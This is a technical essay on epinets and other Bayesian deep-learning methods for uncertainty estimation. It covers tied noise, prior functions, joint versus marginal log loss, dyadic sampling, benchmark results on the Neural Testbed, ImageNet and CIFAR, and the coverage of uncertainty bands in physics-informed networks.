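At familiar inputs, a prior function alone leaves too little spread. In the two-weight example, the copies' predictions at (1, 1) have a standard deviation of 0.07 after nine measurements, while the exact posterior's is 0.32. The measurements are noisy, so nine new ones would have had a different average. The copies all train on the same nine numbers, so their spread leaves out the uncertainty due to this noise.

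The remedy is to give each copy its own noisy targets, with artificial noise of the same variance as the measurement noise. In the one-weight example, where the prior and noise variances are both 1, let $\tilde w$ be a copy's fixed weight and $\varepsilon_i$ the noise it receives on measurement $i$. Its final weight is

$$\hat w=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i+\varepsilon_i)+\tilde w}{N+1}$$

The numerator contains $N$ noise terms and one prior term, each with variance 1, so the variance of $\hat w$ is $(N+1)/(N+1)^2=1/(N+1)$. Both this variance and the mean of $\hat w$ match the exact posterior. Osband and colleagues proved that the procedure draws exact posterior samples for linear models with any number of weights if the prior and the noise are Gaussian.

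After nine measurements, the variance is 0.1, of which 0.09 comes from the noise and only 0.01 from the prior function. Where there are no data, all of it comes from the prior function. Both are therefore necessary, as the standard deviations for the two-weight example show:

| Method, after nine measurements | At (1, 1), as in training | At (1, −1), never seen |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.32 | 1.41 |
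| Noise only | 0.32 | 0 |
| Prior functions only | 0.07 | 1.41 |
| Prior functions only, 4.4 times as large | 0.32 | 6.16 |
| Prior functions and noise | 0.32 | 1.41 |

These figures follow from the published formulas, but the papers do not report them. Mean-field inference gave 0.45 at both inputs, and dropout gave 0.31 at both.

The fourth row of the table is an attempt to make up for missing noise by enlarging the prior functions. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, show that this can work if the data constrain the weights about equally in every direction and the noise is the same everywhere. The right enlargement depends on the number of data points. In general it fails, because without noise the covariance of the weights is proportional to the square of the correct covariance, which exaggerates the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar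 directions. They prove that, however one scales the prior functions, the average divergence between the exact posterior and the ensemble's distribution is at least

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}\ln\frac{1+N\bar\gamma}{1+N\gamma_i}$$

provided the ensemble has the correct mean. Here $d$ is the number of weights, $\gamma_i$ is the ratio of signal to noise in direction $i$, and $\bar\gamma$ is the average of these ratios. The bound is zero if all directions are equally informative. In the two-weight example, the ratios are 2 and 0, so the bound is 0.83 after nine measurements and keeps rising as more arrive.

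Adding Gaussian noise requires knowing how noisy the measurements are. Bootstrapping avoids this by training each copy on a random selection of the data. In their reinforcement learning tests, Osband and colleagues gave each observation a 50% chance of being used by each copy. If the measurements at some input vary widely, the selections differ more there, and so do the copies' predictions. But bootstrapping can't create variation that the data lack. If an agent has received only zero rewards, every selection contains only zeros, and the copies may all learn to predict zero everywhere. Prior functions make that less likely in situations the agent has never seen.

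### Noise tied to the index

An ensemble of 20 copies needs 20 sets of noisy targets, but an epinet has unlimited index values. If the noise were redrawn at every training step, it would average out and every index value would learn the same mean.

Dwaracherla and colleagues used a method in 2020 that ties the noise to the index. They were studying hypermodels, which turn an index into the weights of another network. As in the earlier rule for leaving out classification examples, each data point $i$ has its own fixed random vector $c_i$ of length 1. For index $z$, the target is

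$$y_i+\sigma\,c_i^\top z$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. If $c_i=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $z=(1,\,-0.5)$, the target moves by $0.6-0.4=0.2$ times $\sigma$, and it moves by the same amount whenever that index value comes up. Across index values, the noise on each data point has the required standard deviation. The noise on two data points has a correlation of $c_i^\top c_j$, which is usually close to zero if the index is long.

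### The linear-Gaussian theorem

In the epinet paper, Osband and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, the distribution of predictions from an epinet trained with tied noise converges to the exact Bayesian posterior as the number $D$ of index values in the vector $z$ grows. The theorem assumes that the true function is linear with a Gaussian prior on its weights, and that the measurement noise is Gaussian with a known variance. The base network, learnable part and prior network are all linear in the input, and the last two are also linear in the index. Training minimises the squared error against the noisy targets, with weight decay that matches the prior.

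The one-weight example shows why. The output is $\zeta+z^\top v$, where $\zeta$ is the base network's weight and $v$ is the spread vector, the sum of a learnable vector and a fixed prior vector $p$ of length 1. For any fixed vector $a$, the average of $(z^\top a)^2$ over a standard Gaussian index is $\|a\|^2$. The total loss, averaged over the index, is therefore

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[(\zeta-y_i)^2+\|v-c_i\|^2\Bigr]+\zeta^2+\|v-p\|^2$$

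The last two terms are weight decay on the base network and on the learnable part. The loss pulls $v$ towards each of the noise vectors and towards the prior vector, so the minimum is at their average:

$$\zeta=\frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i,\qquad v=\frac{1}{N+1}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i+p\Bigr)$$

The base network gives the exact posterior mean. The variance of the epinet's predictions is the squared length of $v$. If the $N+1$ vectors were at right angles to each other, their sum would have squared length $N+1$ by Pythagoras' theorem, and the variance would be $1/(N+1)$, as in the exact posterior. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, which is why the result for epinets requires a long index.

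Without tied noise, the loss pulls $v$ towards zero at every measurement instead of towards $c_i$. The minimum is then $v=p/(N+1)$ and the variance is $1/(N+1)^2$:

| Standard deviation | After 9 measurements | After 99 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.316 | 0.1 |
| Epinet with tied noise and a very long index | 0.316 | 0.1 |
| Epinet without tied noise | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Without tied noise, an epinet's spread is about three times too narrow after nine measurements and ten times too narrow after 99, so its overconfidence grows with the amount of data. These figures come from applying Osband and colleagues' solution to the example and do not appear in their paper. If weight decay were also removed, the cancellation would be complete, leaving no spread after a single measurement.

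The standard deviation of the artificial noise also has to match that of the real noise. If it is half as large and nothing else changes, the spread after nine measurements is 0.18 instead of 0.316. The theorem guarantees only the exact posterior, so a bad prior distorts an epinet's estimates just as it distorts a Bayesian neural network's.

### How long the index has to be

With a short index, the random vectors overlap, which makes their sum too long or too short. The overlap $c_i^\top c_j$ of two random vectors of length 1 averages zero and has variance $1/D$. Adding up the overlaps of all pairs gives the typical error of the epinet's variance, as a fraction of the correct value:

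$$\sqrt{\frac{2N}{(N+1)\,D}}$$

After nine measurements, this error in the variance is 47% for an index of eight numbers, as used on the Neural Testbed, and 24% for an index of 30, as used on ImageNet. (These figures too are calculations for the example, not published results.) The errors in the standard deviation are about half as large. The variance is correct on average over many random choices of the vectors, but each epinet keeps the same vectors, so more data do not remove its error. Halving the error requires an index four times as long. With an index of one number, every vector is 1 or −1, and after nine measurements the ten vectors cancel exactly about a quarter of the time, leaving no spread.

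Another reason models with many weights need a longer index is that an epinet that is linear in the index can vary in at most $D$ independent directions. With 2,048 features and an index of 30 numbers, as on ImageNet, the spread of a linear epinet's score for any one class would be zero in at least 2,018 independent directions, however little data it had seen. The published epinet is not linear in the index, so neither this limit nor the theorem strictly applies to it.

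*Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) later proved a sufficient index length for some linear models. It studied an agent that repeatedly chooses among options, so its earlier predictions affect which data it sees next. With high probability, the covariance stays between one half and three halves of the exact value if the index length is of order $d\log T$, where $d$ is the number of weights and $T$ the number of choices. The constant in this bound is large. For one weight, nine measurements and 95% confidence, the bound requires about 3,500 index numbers, far more than seems necessary given that the typical error with 30 is 24%.

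The same research group obtained a more precise result for a simpler case, an agent that learns a separate value for every combination of situation and action. In *Q-Star Meets Scalable Posterior Sampling*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) update each value with the same algebra as in the one-weight example. To keep the variance within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the correct variance, the index length has to be proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ times a logarithm of the size of the problem. They leave networks that learn their own features to future work.

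### From linear models to deep classifiers

The theorem covers a linear model with Gaussian noise, which doesn't need an epinet because there is a formula for its exact posterior. *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) similarly finds that ensembles have no clear advantage in that setting. Osband and colleagues call their theorem a "sanity check". No comparable guarantee exists for deep classifiers.

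The published classifiers and the losses in *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* also leave out the tied noise. If these networks behaved like the one-weight example, they would be overconfident near their training data.

Leaving out tied noise may do less harm in practice. People almost always give the same photograph the same label, so there is little noise to imitate. In the one-weight example with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the exact spread after nine measurements is 0.033, and an epinet without tied noise has a spread of 0.001. That is about 30 times too narrow, but the difference is only 0.03. On the testbed, Osband and colleagues also adjusted the prior scale to the amount of data and noise. This can make up for missing noise on familiar inputs, but it may produce too much spread on unfamiliar ones, as in the two-weight table.

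Joint predictions on ImageNet improved after the temperature adjustment, which is consistent with the epinet's spread being too narrow. But the adjustment also makes each prediction more extreme, so it may have helped for another reason.

The best evidence on how much each ingredient matters in deep networks comes from ensembles. Dwaracherla and colleagues, from the same DeepMind team, compared plain ensembles, ensembles with prior functions, and ensembles with both prior functions and bootstrapping. On the Neural Testbed, prior functions clearly improved joint predictions. Bootstrapping added nothing when the researchers tuned the settings for each problem, but it helped when they used the same settings for all problems. It also helped when they made the noise uneven by mislabelling a quarter of the training examples in one of the two classes.

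The results for CIFAR-10 photographs were similar. Prior functions helped most when there were few training images. With clean labels, bootstrapping gave no further benefit, and keeping only half the images for each network made predictions worse. The researchers then mislabelled a quarter of the images in five of the ten classes. Prior functions alone now did hardly better than a plain ensemble, but bootstrapping that kept 75% or 90% of the images clearly improved joint predictions. If epinets behave the same way, omitting the noise matters little for clean photographs and more for data such as medical records or customer choices, where similar cases often have different outcomes.

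Theory for very wide networks partly connects linear models to deep ones. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) summarises earlier proofs that such networks behave almost like linear models during training. With suitable prior functions added, the trained network follows a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions with exact Bayesian formulas.

The requirements for a suitable prior network are restrictive. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) analyses a related method, in which a network learns to imitate a fixed random one and its remaining error indicates how unfamiliar an input is. To make that error match Bayesian inference in the limit of infinite width, the paper constructs a special random target from the trained network's starting weights, and it describes the target's form as "crucially important". The prior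 networks in published epinets are ordinary small random networks, not designed to meet such a condition.

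## Should uncertainty be judged one prediction at a time or jointly?

The epinet's developers judge it mainly by joint log loss, which measures how well a model predicts several labels at once. Most research on Bayesian deep learning instead reports accuracy, marginal log loss and calibration error, which evaluate predictions of one label at a time. The choice of measure largely determines how the epinet compares with other methods. In the developers' tests, adding an epinet to a network greatly improves its joint log loss but hardly changes its marginal scores, so someone who needs only single predictions has little reason to add one.

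### Decisions that depend on several labels

Wen and colleagues illustrate the case for joint scores with a service that recommends two films out of four and wants the viewer to enjoy at least one. The viewer is equally likely to be of either of two types, and the service doesn't know which. These are the probabilities that the viewer enjoys each film:

| Viewer | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
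|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Type B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Unknown type | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Films 3 and 4 have better marginal predictions than films 1 and 2, but a viewer of either type has about a 13% chance of disliking both 3 and 4, and is almost certain to enjoy one of 1 and 2. Detecting this difference between the pairs requires a joint prediction.

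Osband and colleagues prove that perfect marginal predictions can lead to decisions no better than random guesses. In their construction, there are $\tau$ labels, each either +1 or −1. All the labels are always equal, and both signs are equally likely. The decision-maker chooses a guess $a_t$ of +1 or −1 for each label $y_t$ and receives the reward

$$r=1-\Bigl(\frac1\tau\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}a_t\,y_t\Bigr)^2$$

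The sum is the number of right guesses minus the number of wrong ones, so the reward reaches its maximum of 1 when exactly half the guesses are right. Because the labels are tied, guessing +1 for half of them and −1 for the other half always earns that maximum if the number of labels is even.

A model that gives each label the correct marginal probability of 0.5 and multiplies these probabilities together treats the labels as independent coin tosses. Under this model, every set of guesses has the same expected reward, $1-1/\tau$, so the model offers no basis for choosing among them. Picking at random does earn $1-1/\tau$ on average.

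With two labels, random guessing earns 0.5 and the best decision earns 1. With ten labels, random guessing earns 0.9, so ignoring the tie loses only 0.1. The theorem therefore shows that good marginal predictions can fail to guide a decision, but not that the resulting loss is usually large.

A second theorem limits the damage when joint predictions are good. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let $P$ be the best joint prediction anyone could make from the training data, and let $\hat P$ be the model's. If $\hat a$ is the action that looks best according to $\hat P$, then

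$$\mathbb E[r(\hat a)]\;\ge\;\max_a\mathbb E[r(a)]-\sqrt{2\,\mathbb E\bigl[\text{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P)\bigr]}$$

The divergence is how far the model's expected joint log loss exceeds the lowest achievable one. If the excess is 0.005, the lost reward is at most 0.1, and if it is 0.02, the lost reward is at most 0.2. Once the excess reaches 0.5, the theorem gives no useful limit, because the limit is then at least 1, the whole range of possible rewards.

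The inequality holds for any number of labels, including one, so a small excess in marginal log loss gives the same guarantee for a decision that depends on a single label. Joint scores matter when a decision involves several labels and learning one of them would change the prediction for another.

### Dyadic sampling

Labels of randomly chosen test inputs are often almost unrelated, which makes joint predictions hard to test. In *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with a bag of coins, each with its own unknown bias. Suppose one model treats tosses of the same coin as related and another treats all tosses as independent. Their predictions differ only if the same coin is tossed more than once. With 1,000 coins and batches of ten tosses, each of a randomly chosen coin, this happens in about 4% of batches, so the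 two models nearly always get the same score.

The problem also arises in logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. When each input had five or more numbers, even batches of 10,000 random inputs did not produce a twofold difference between the correct model and one that always predicts 50%.

Their solution is dyadic sampling:

1. Draw two test inputs at random, called anchor points.
2. Fill a batch of ten places, choosing one of the two anchor points at random for each place.
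3. Compute the model's joint log loss for the ten labels.
4. Repeat for many pairs of anchor points and average the results.

A single anchor point would not be enough. In the coin example, a model that treats all the coins as having the same unknown bias would get the best possible score on repeated tosses of one coin, although it would be useless for choosing between coins. With two anchor points, the model would score worse because it links unrelated coins.

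Two anchor points are enough in principle for Gaussian processes, because means and pairwise covariances describe the whole distribution, but they are not enough in general. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that a method could do very well on dyadic batches and very badly on large batches of random inputs. This weakens the link between dyadic scores and good decisions, because the second theorem requires good joint predictions for the inputs that the decision involves.

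### The Neural Testbed

In the first version of the Neural Testbed, each input was only two numbers, so ten random inputs were close enough together for their labels to be related. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) used it in *The Neural Testbed* to compare seven methods, not yet including the epinet. The data are synthetic, so the researchers know the true probabilities. The table gives each method's log loss minus the log loss of the true probabilities.

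| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Marginal loss | Joint loss, ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 79.3% | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 79.3% | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 79.3% | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 79.0% | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
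| Stochastic-gradient sampler | 79.6% | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

An ordinary network multiplies its marginal probabilities to get a joint prediction, so its joint loss for ten labels should be ten times its marginal loss. The measured ratio is 10.6, which roughly indicates the error in these estimates. The ratio is between 10.5 and 10.7 for dropout, Bayes by Backprop and the plain ensemble, so their joint predictions were almost no better than multiplying their marginal probabilities. It is between 7.8 and 8.5 for the hypermodel, the sampler and the ensemble with prior functions.

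The sampler should come closest to exact Bayesian inference, given enough computation, and it had the best joint score. This supports using joint loss to measure the quality of an approximate posterior. The sampler also needed orders of magnitude more computation than the other methods.

The methods with the best joint scores had slightly higher calibration errors than the ordinary network, so a better joint score doesn't imply better calibration. However, the researchers tuned every method for a combination of marginal and joint loss, not for calibration.

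Osband and colleagues repeated the comparison with data from networks of other widths and with other activation functions. The methods' joint scores showed a similar pattern each time, but their marginal scores sometimes showed the opposite. In their tests, joint scores correlated with the quality of sequential decisions, and marginal scores did not.

A larger version of the testbed, scored with dyadic batches, included the epinet as an eighth method. Its problems have 2, 10 or 100 input dimensions, three noise levels, and 1 to 1,000 training examples per dimension. After tuning, all eight methods made similar marginal predictions. The epinet had a much better joint score than a plain ensemble of 100 networks, although the whole model was less than twice the size of one ensemble member. Osband and colleagues call its results "still compelling" compared with those of ensembles with prior functions.

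Judging by the plot's axis, the joint losses range from roughly 0.6 to 1.6, all above 0.5, where the second theorem stops giving any guarantee. The comparison isn't exact, because the testbed measures distance from the true probabilities, while the theorem uses distance from the best prediction that the training data allow. The relevant distances are therefore smaller, by an unknown amount. Only experiments with decisions can show whether these joint scores lead to better decisions.

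The differences between methods also appear on real data. Osband and colleagues tested the original seven methods on ten datasets, ranging from 120 measurements of iris flowers to 240,000 handwritten digits. None had a significantly better marginal score than the ordinary network, but their joint scores differed greatly. The correlation between the methods' joint scores on real data and on the testbed was 0.94 (interval 0.86 to 0.99).

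### ImageNet and CIFAR

On the ImageNet photographs, Osband and colleagues compared ResNets of four sizes, the same ResNets with epinets, and ensembles of up to 100 separately trained ResNet-50s. Adding an epinet made little difference to accuracy or marginal log loss. But a ResNet with an epinet had much lower joint log loss than the ensemble of 100. The ensemble has about 2.6 billion weights, while ResNet-50 with its epinet has fewer than 40 million.

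The size of the gain can only be estimated, because Osband and colleagues give the results as plots. The marginal log loss axis is marked from 0.80 to 0.90. In a dyadic batch of ten, an ordinary network's joint loss is on average ten times its marginal loss, so it would be about 8 to 9. The joint log loss axis is marked from 4 to 8, so the epinet may have cut joint loss by about half.

They also tested four methods from Uncertainty Baselines, a public collection of code. These need only one trained network:

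| Method | How it works | Result on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Runs the network with random units switched off | Slightly better marginal log loss and noticeably better joint log loss than a ResNet |
| Multi-input multi-output network | Trains one network to make several separate predictions | Better marginal scores, but no further joint gain |
| Spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process | Uses an approximate Gaussian process as the output layer | Lower accuracy, and a worse joint score than an ensemble of ten |
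| Heteroscedastic classifier | Adds random noise to the class scores, with a size that depends on the image | A joint score close to that of the ensemble of 100 |

Dropout needed ten passes through the whole network, and an ensemble that took a similar amount of compute to run did better. The heteroscedastic classifier, which is mathematically a kind of epinet, came closest to the epinet's score.

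The researchers tuned these four methods for joint log loss while keeping their marginal log loss no worse than the published figures, so it is unlikely that the epinet did better only because the others had been tuned for a different score.

However, the large ensembles that epinets beat on ImageNet had no prior functions. On the first testbed, prior functions reduced an ensemble's joint loss from 1.356 to 1.015, so they might have narrowed the gap on ImageNet too. The ImageNet test therefore doesn't establish how epinets compare with ensembles that also have prior functions.

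The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The researchers used ResNets with 18 to 110 layers and ensembles of up to 100 ResNet-18s. Epinets gave no particular advantage in accuracy or marginal log loss, but their joint log loss was much lower than that of even the largest ensembles.

### Repeated photographs with only one label

Dyadic batches contain exact copies of two photographs, so a model could exploit the repetition, which Osband and colleagues describe as "cheating". To check for this, they randomly cropped and flipped each copy so that no two images in a batch were identical, and kept the original labels. Joint losses rose for every method, but the epinet's was still far lower than those of the ResNets and the ensembles.

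Cropping and flipping don't fix a more basic limitation. ImageNet records one label per photograph, so every copy has the same label and the test never includes disagreement between labels. This matters for ambiguous images like the rabbit-or-duck drawing. The models below all give "rabbit" a marginal probability of 0.5 for that drawing, so marginal log loss can't distinguish them. Where the table lists two probabilities, each applies to half the index values. The last two columns give the joint log loss for ten labels of the drawing.

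| Probability of "rabbit" | Ten matching labels | Five of each label |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 2.92 | 9.16 |
| 0.94 or 0.06 | 1.30 | 14.47 |
| 1 or 0 | 0.69 | Infinite |

More extreme samples score better when all the labels match and worse when the labels are split. On ImageNet and CIFAR, labels for the same photograph always match, so a model is never penalized for treating real ambiguity as missing knowledge. The Neural Testbed is a better test in this respect because it draws a new label for each copy of an input, and some of those labels differ.

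An ordinary classifier could get an excellent score on ImageNet without learning anything new. Suppose each index value picks one label for each photograph, at random according to the classifier's own probabilities, and assigns it a probability of 1 for every copy. The marginal predictions stay the same. But a dyadic batch contains only two different photographs, so the expected joint loss falls from ten times the marginal loss to about twice. With a marginal loss of 0.8 to 0.9, it would be about 1.6 to 1.8, far below the lowest mark on the ImageNet plot. (This is a calculation, not a published experiment, and it assumes enough samples to compute the probabilities accurately.)

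A version that recognises only exact copies would fail if the images were cropped and flipped. Adding the same suitable random noise to every image's class scores should still work, as long as cropping hardly changes those scores. Similarly, the heteroscedastic classifier models aleatoric uncertainty, yet it scored close to an ensemble of 100 on a test meant to reward knowledge of epistemic uncertainty.

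People rarely disagree about what an ImageNet photograph shows, so it is largely correct to treat doubt about its label as missing knowledge. But joint scores were originally used to find out whether a model can tell missing knowledge from noise, and a test without noise can't show that.

The table also helps explain why rescaling the epinet's outputs with a temperature below 1 improved its joint log loss on ImageNet more than its marginal scores. Dividing the class scores of the model with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 by a temperature of 0.5 changes those probabilities to 0.94 and 0.06. Without further training, the joint loss for ten matching labels falls from 2.92 to 1.30, while the marginal prediction stays the same.

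Temperature rescaling is unlikely to explain the epinet's whole advantage, because the epinet also did better on CIFAR, where the researchers did not tune the temperature. Even so, a difference in joint loss between two methods is hard to interpret unless the temperature was tuned for both.

### Fixed models and models that keep learning

Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022), in *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference, Active Learning*, argue that the two scores suit different uses. Their argument begins with the chain rule of probability, which splits a joint log loss into a series of single predictions:

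$$-\ln\hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau)=\sum_{i=1}^{\tau}-\ln\hat P(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Each term is the model's loss on one label, given the earlier labels. If ten people all call the drawing a rabbit, the missing-data model has a loss of $\ln 2$ on the first label and zero on the other nine. The noise model has a loss of $\ln 2$ on all ten because the earlier labels don't change its predictions.

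Joint log loss measures how well a model would predict if it kept updating on new labels, while marginal log loss measures how well it predicts if it stays fixed. Kirsch and colleagues conclude that marginal loss is the right score for a model trained once and then used unchanged, and joint loss for one that continues to learn.

This rule is useful but slightly too narrow, because joint predictions can also matter for a fixed model. The film service learns nothing about its viewer before making its recommendation, but it needs joint predictions because its success depends on two films together.

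Kirsch and colleagues also tested whether joint predictions let a model learn without retraining. The method is to draw many samples from the model and give more weight to those that predicted the new labels well. They applied it to dropout networks that classified handwritten digits, using 10,000 dropout samples and five new examples at a time. The table shows the average changes compared with ignoring the new examples:

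| New examples | Reweighting: accuracy | Reweighting: log loss | Retraining: accuracy | Retraining: log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen to be informative | −5.7 points | +0.16 | +2.0 points | −0.062 |
| Chosen at random | 0.0 points | 0.00 | +1.8 points | −0.075 |

Retraining on the five examples helped whether they were random or informative. Reweighting the dropout samples made no difference with random examples and hurt performance with informative ones, where a good update matters most. This is direct evidence that dropout's joint predictions can be too poor to learn from, although it comes from an initial experiment on one dataset.

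Kirsch and colleagues suspect that simple sampling can't cover so many possible settings of the weights. They expect that deep ensembles might also struggle, because they have only a few members to reweight. An epinet can produce thousands of samples with little compute, but they all come from one small network, so it is unclear whether an epinet would do better, and the experiment did not include one.

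Their main criticism of dyadic sampling is that it tests updates on only two inputs at a time. They propose two harder tests based on active learning, in which a model selects which examples people label next. The first puts duplicates in the pool of unlabelled examples. A model with poor joint predictions won't account for how little a second copy adds, and may keep selecting the same example. The second compares reweighting with retraining over a long series of informative examples.

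### Evidence that would settle the question

The developers' results show that epinets do well on dyadic batches, but not that this is the score users should care about. The most useful next test would use photographs that many people have labelled independently. An epinet that separates the two kinds of uncertainty should have a low joint loss both where people agree and where they disagree. The test should also include ensembles with prior functions and the artificial classifier that commits to one label per photograph. If that classifier matched the epinet on photographs with a single label but failed where people disagreed, it would confirm that the ImageNet score does not test how well a model handles photographs that people label differently.

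Repeating Kirsch and colleagues' comparison of reweighting with retraining on an epinet would test whether good joint predictions indicate that a model can learn from new examples. If reweighting the epinet's samples recovered most of the benefit of retraining, its joint predictions would be useful beyond the benchmark. If reweighting failed as it did with dropout, a good dyadic score would be weak evidence of that ability.

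The choice between scores depends on which one better predicts how well real decisions turn out. The DeepMind team that developed the epinet ran all the epinet comparisons described here, so another group should test this, choosing the tasks in advance and tuning every method equally, including its temperature. Some tasks should depend on one label and others on several related labels. If marginal scores predicted success on the first kind and joint scores on the second, each score would be suited to its own kind of task. If joint scores failed to predict success even when the labels were related, the main argument for judging epinets by them would fail.

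## How often do the uncertainty bands contain the truth?

Joint log loss suits models that assign labels. Scientists and engineers more often predict quantities, such as pressures or temperatures, and need to know whether a nominal 95% band contains the true value about 95% of the time. There is little evidence on this for epinets. Their developers tested them mainly on classification, and Nair and colleagues appear to have published the only comparison of coverage for epinets, dropout and Bayesian networks. In their test, the epinet's bands usually contained the whole true curve, while the Bayesian bands sometimes missed almost half of it. Several features of the test make it hard to tell how much of that difference comes from the methods.

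### Physics problems with known answers

A physics-informed neural network learns a function that has to fit a set of measurements and satisfy a known physical equation. Its training loss penalises departures from both.

One example is the Poisson equation in one dimension, $u''(x)=f(x)$, where $u$ might be the steady temperature along a rod and $f$ depends on how the rod is heated. With $N$ measurements $y_i$ and $M$ points $s_j$ at which the program checks the equation, the loss is

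$$\frac{\lambda_1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(u_\theta(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2+\frac{\lambda_2}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\bigl(u_\theta''(s_j)-f(s_j)\bigr)^2$$

plus a similar term for the known values at the ends of the rod. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between measurements and physics. The equation lets the network make predictions where nobody has measured anything, but it does not remove all uncertainty. Yu, Ho and Wang (2025), in *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, point out that the program checks the equation at only finitely many points, which may not be enough to determine the solution.

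Nair and colleagues added an epinet to an already trained physics-informed network and called the result an E-PINN. They compared it with dropout and with a Bayesian version sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The four test problems were small and one-dimensional, and included fitting a known curve to noisy measurements, solving the linear Poisson equation, and solving a nonlinear version of it. Because the true solutions were known, the researchers could check how much of each one lay inside the bands.

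These are the most informative results from the first version of the study, published in March 2025:

| Problem | Method | Coverage | Compared with the 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Bayesian network | 0.84 and 0.86 | 11 and 9 points below |
| Regression | Epinet | 1.00 | 5 points above |
| Regression | Dropout | 1.00 | 5 points above |
| Nonlinear Poisson, noise of 0.01 | Bayesian network | 1.00 | 5 points above |
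| Nonlinear Poisson, higher noise | Bayesian network | 0.54 | 41 points below |
| Nonlinear Poisson, higher noise | Epinet | 1.00 | 5 points above |
| Linear Poisson, one noise level | Epinet | 0.91 | 4 points below |
| Linear Poisson, one noise level | Dropout with a 2% rate | 0.88 | 7 points below |

In regression, the epinet had a clear advantage over dropout because their bands contained the truth equally often, but the dropout bands were up to about five times wider. The Bayesian network's bands missed part of the curve, so comparing it with the epinet is less simple.

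The epinet also needed less computation, because it runs the base network only once for each input, while the other two methods ran a whole network thousands of times. In the abstract of a November 2025 revision, Nair and colleagues describe the amount of computation as "substantially lower" and the epinet's coverage as "calibrated". They add that the Bayesian bands contained the truth too rarely where they were narrower.

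Calling the March figures "calibrated" is generous. The epinet's bands contained the truth 91% of the time on the linear Poisson problem and 100% of the time on some others, so if the target is 95%, it came closer on linear Poisson. A user who wants to avoid missing the truth might still prefer 100%.

### How much one curve can show

Each of these coverage figures describes a band around a single smooth curve, and the points on such a curve tend to lie inside or outside the band together. This effect can be strong, as in the linear Poisson equation. Two functions with the same second derivative can differ only by a straight line, so if a network satisfies the equation exactly, its error is a straight line determined by the errors at the two ends.

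Suppose the network's prediction is 0.1 too high at both ends. It is then 0.1 too high everywhere. A band that extends 0.09 on either side of the prediction contains none of the true curve, and one that extends 0.11 contains all of it. Coverage jumps from 0 to 1.00 although the second band is only 22% wider. (This is an illustration, not one of the published tests.)

A band with the right coverage on average could contain one curve completely and miss much of the next. A single coverage of 0.54 may therefore reflect a slightly narrow band and an unlucky set of measurements, and a coverage of 1.00 does not prove that a band is too wide. Telling these cases apart would require repeating each test many times with fresh noise, or on many different equations, and averaging the results.

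The March 2025 version also contains a contradiction. The text describes the Bayesian bands as missing the true solution of the nonlinear Poisson problem at a noise level of 0.01, but the results table gives a coverage of 1.00 for that case. This does not affect the low figure of 0.54, which is for the higher noise level, but it is a reason for caution about the details.

### Why the Bayesian bands may have missed

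A Bayesian band can contain the truth too rarely even when there is no error in the calculation. In the one-weight example, where the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, the exact band after nine measurements extends 0.63 on either side of the posterior mean. If one repeats the nine measurements many times for a given true weight, the band contains that weight this often:

| True weight | Coverage of the exact Bayesian band |
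|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5% |
| 1 | 95.5% |
| 3 | 86.5% |
| 5 | 67.1% |

Coverage averages about 95% if the true weight comes from the prior, but it is not 95% for every weight. A true weight of 3, for example, is implausible under this prior, which pulls the estimate away from it. A network's prior is much harder to check than this one, so a Bayesian network with coverage of 0.84 may simply have had an unsuitable prior. Shih, Jiang and Liang (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Extended Fiducial Inference*, consider this a fundamental limitation. They argue that nobody can determine, without additional information, which prior will give honest confidence sets, meaning sets that contain the truth at the stated rate. They make the same objection to the choice of a dropout rate.

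The sampler is another possible cause. Nair and colleagues kept the settings of their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo sampler fixed, and settings that work well for one posterior can work badly for another. A chain that visits only part of the posterior will usually give bands that are too narrow. *Randomized Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Bayesian Data Assimilation* (2024) reports that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo failed to converge on nonlinear inverse problems, in which the network infers unknown properties of a physical system from noisy observations. Those problems are harder than solving a fully specified equation, so this finding doesn't explain the 0.54, but it does show the need to check the sampler before blaming Bayesian inference.

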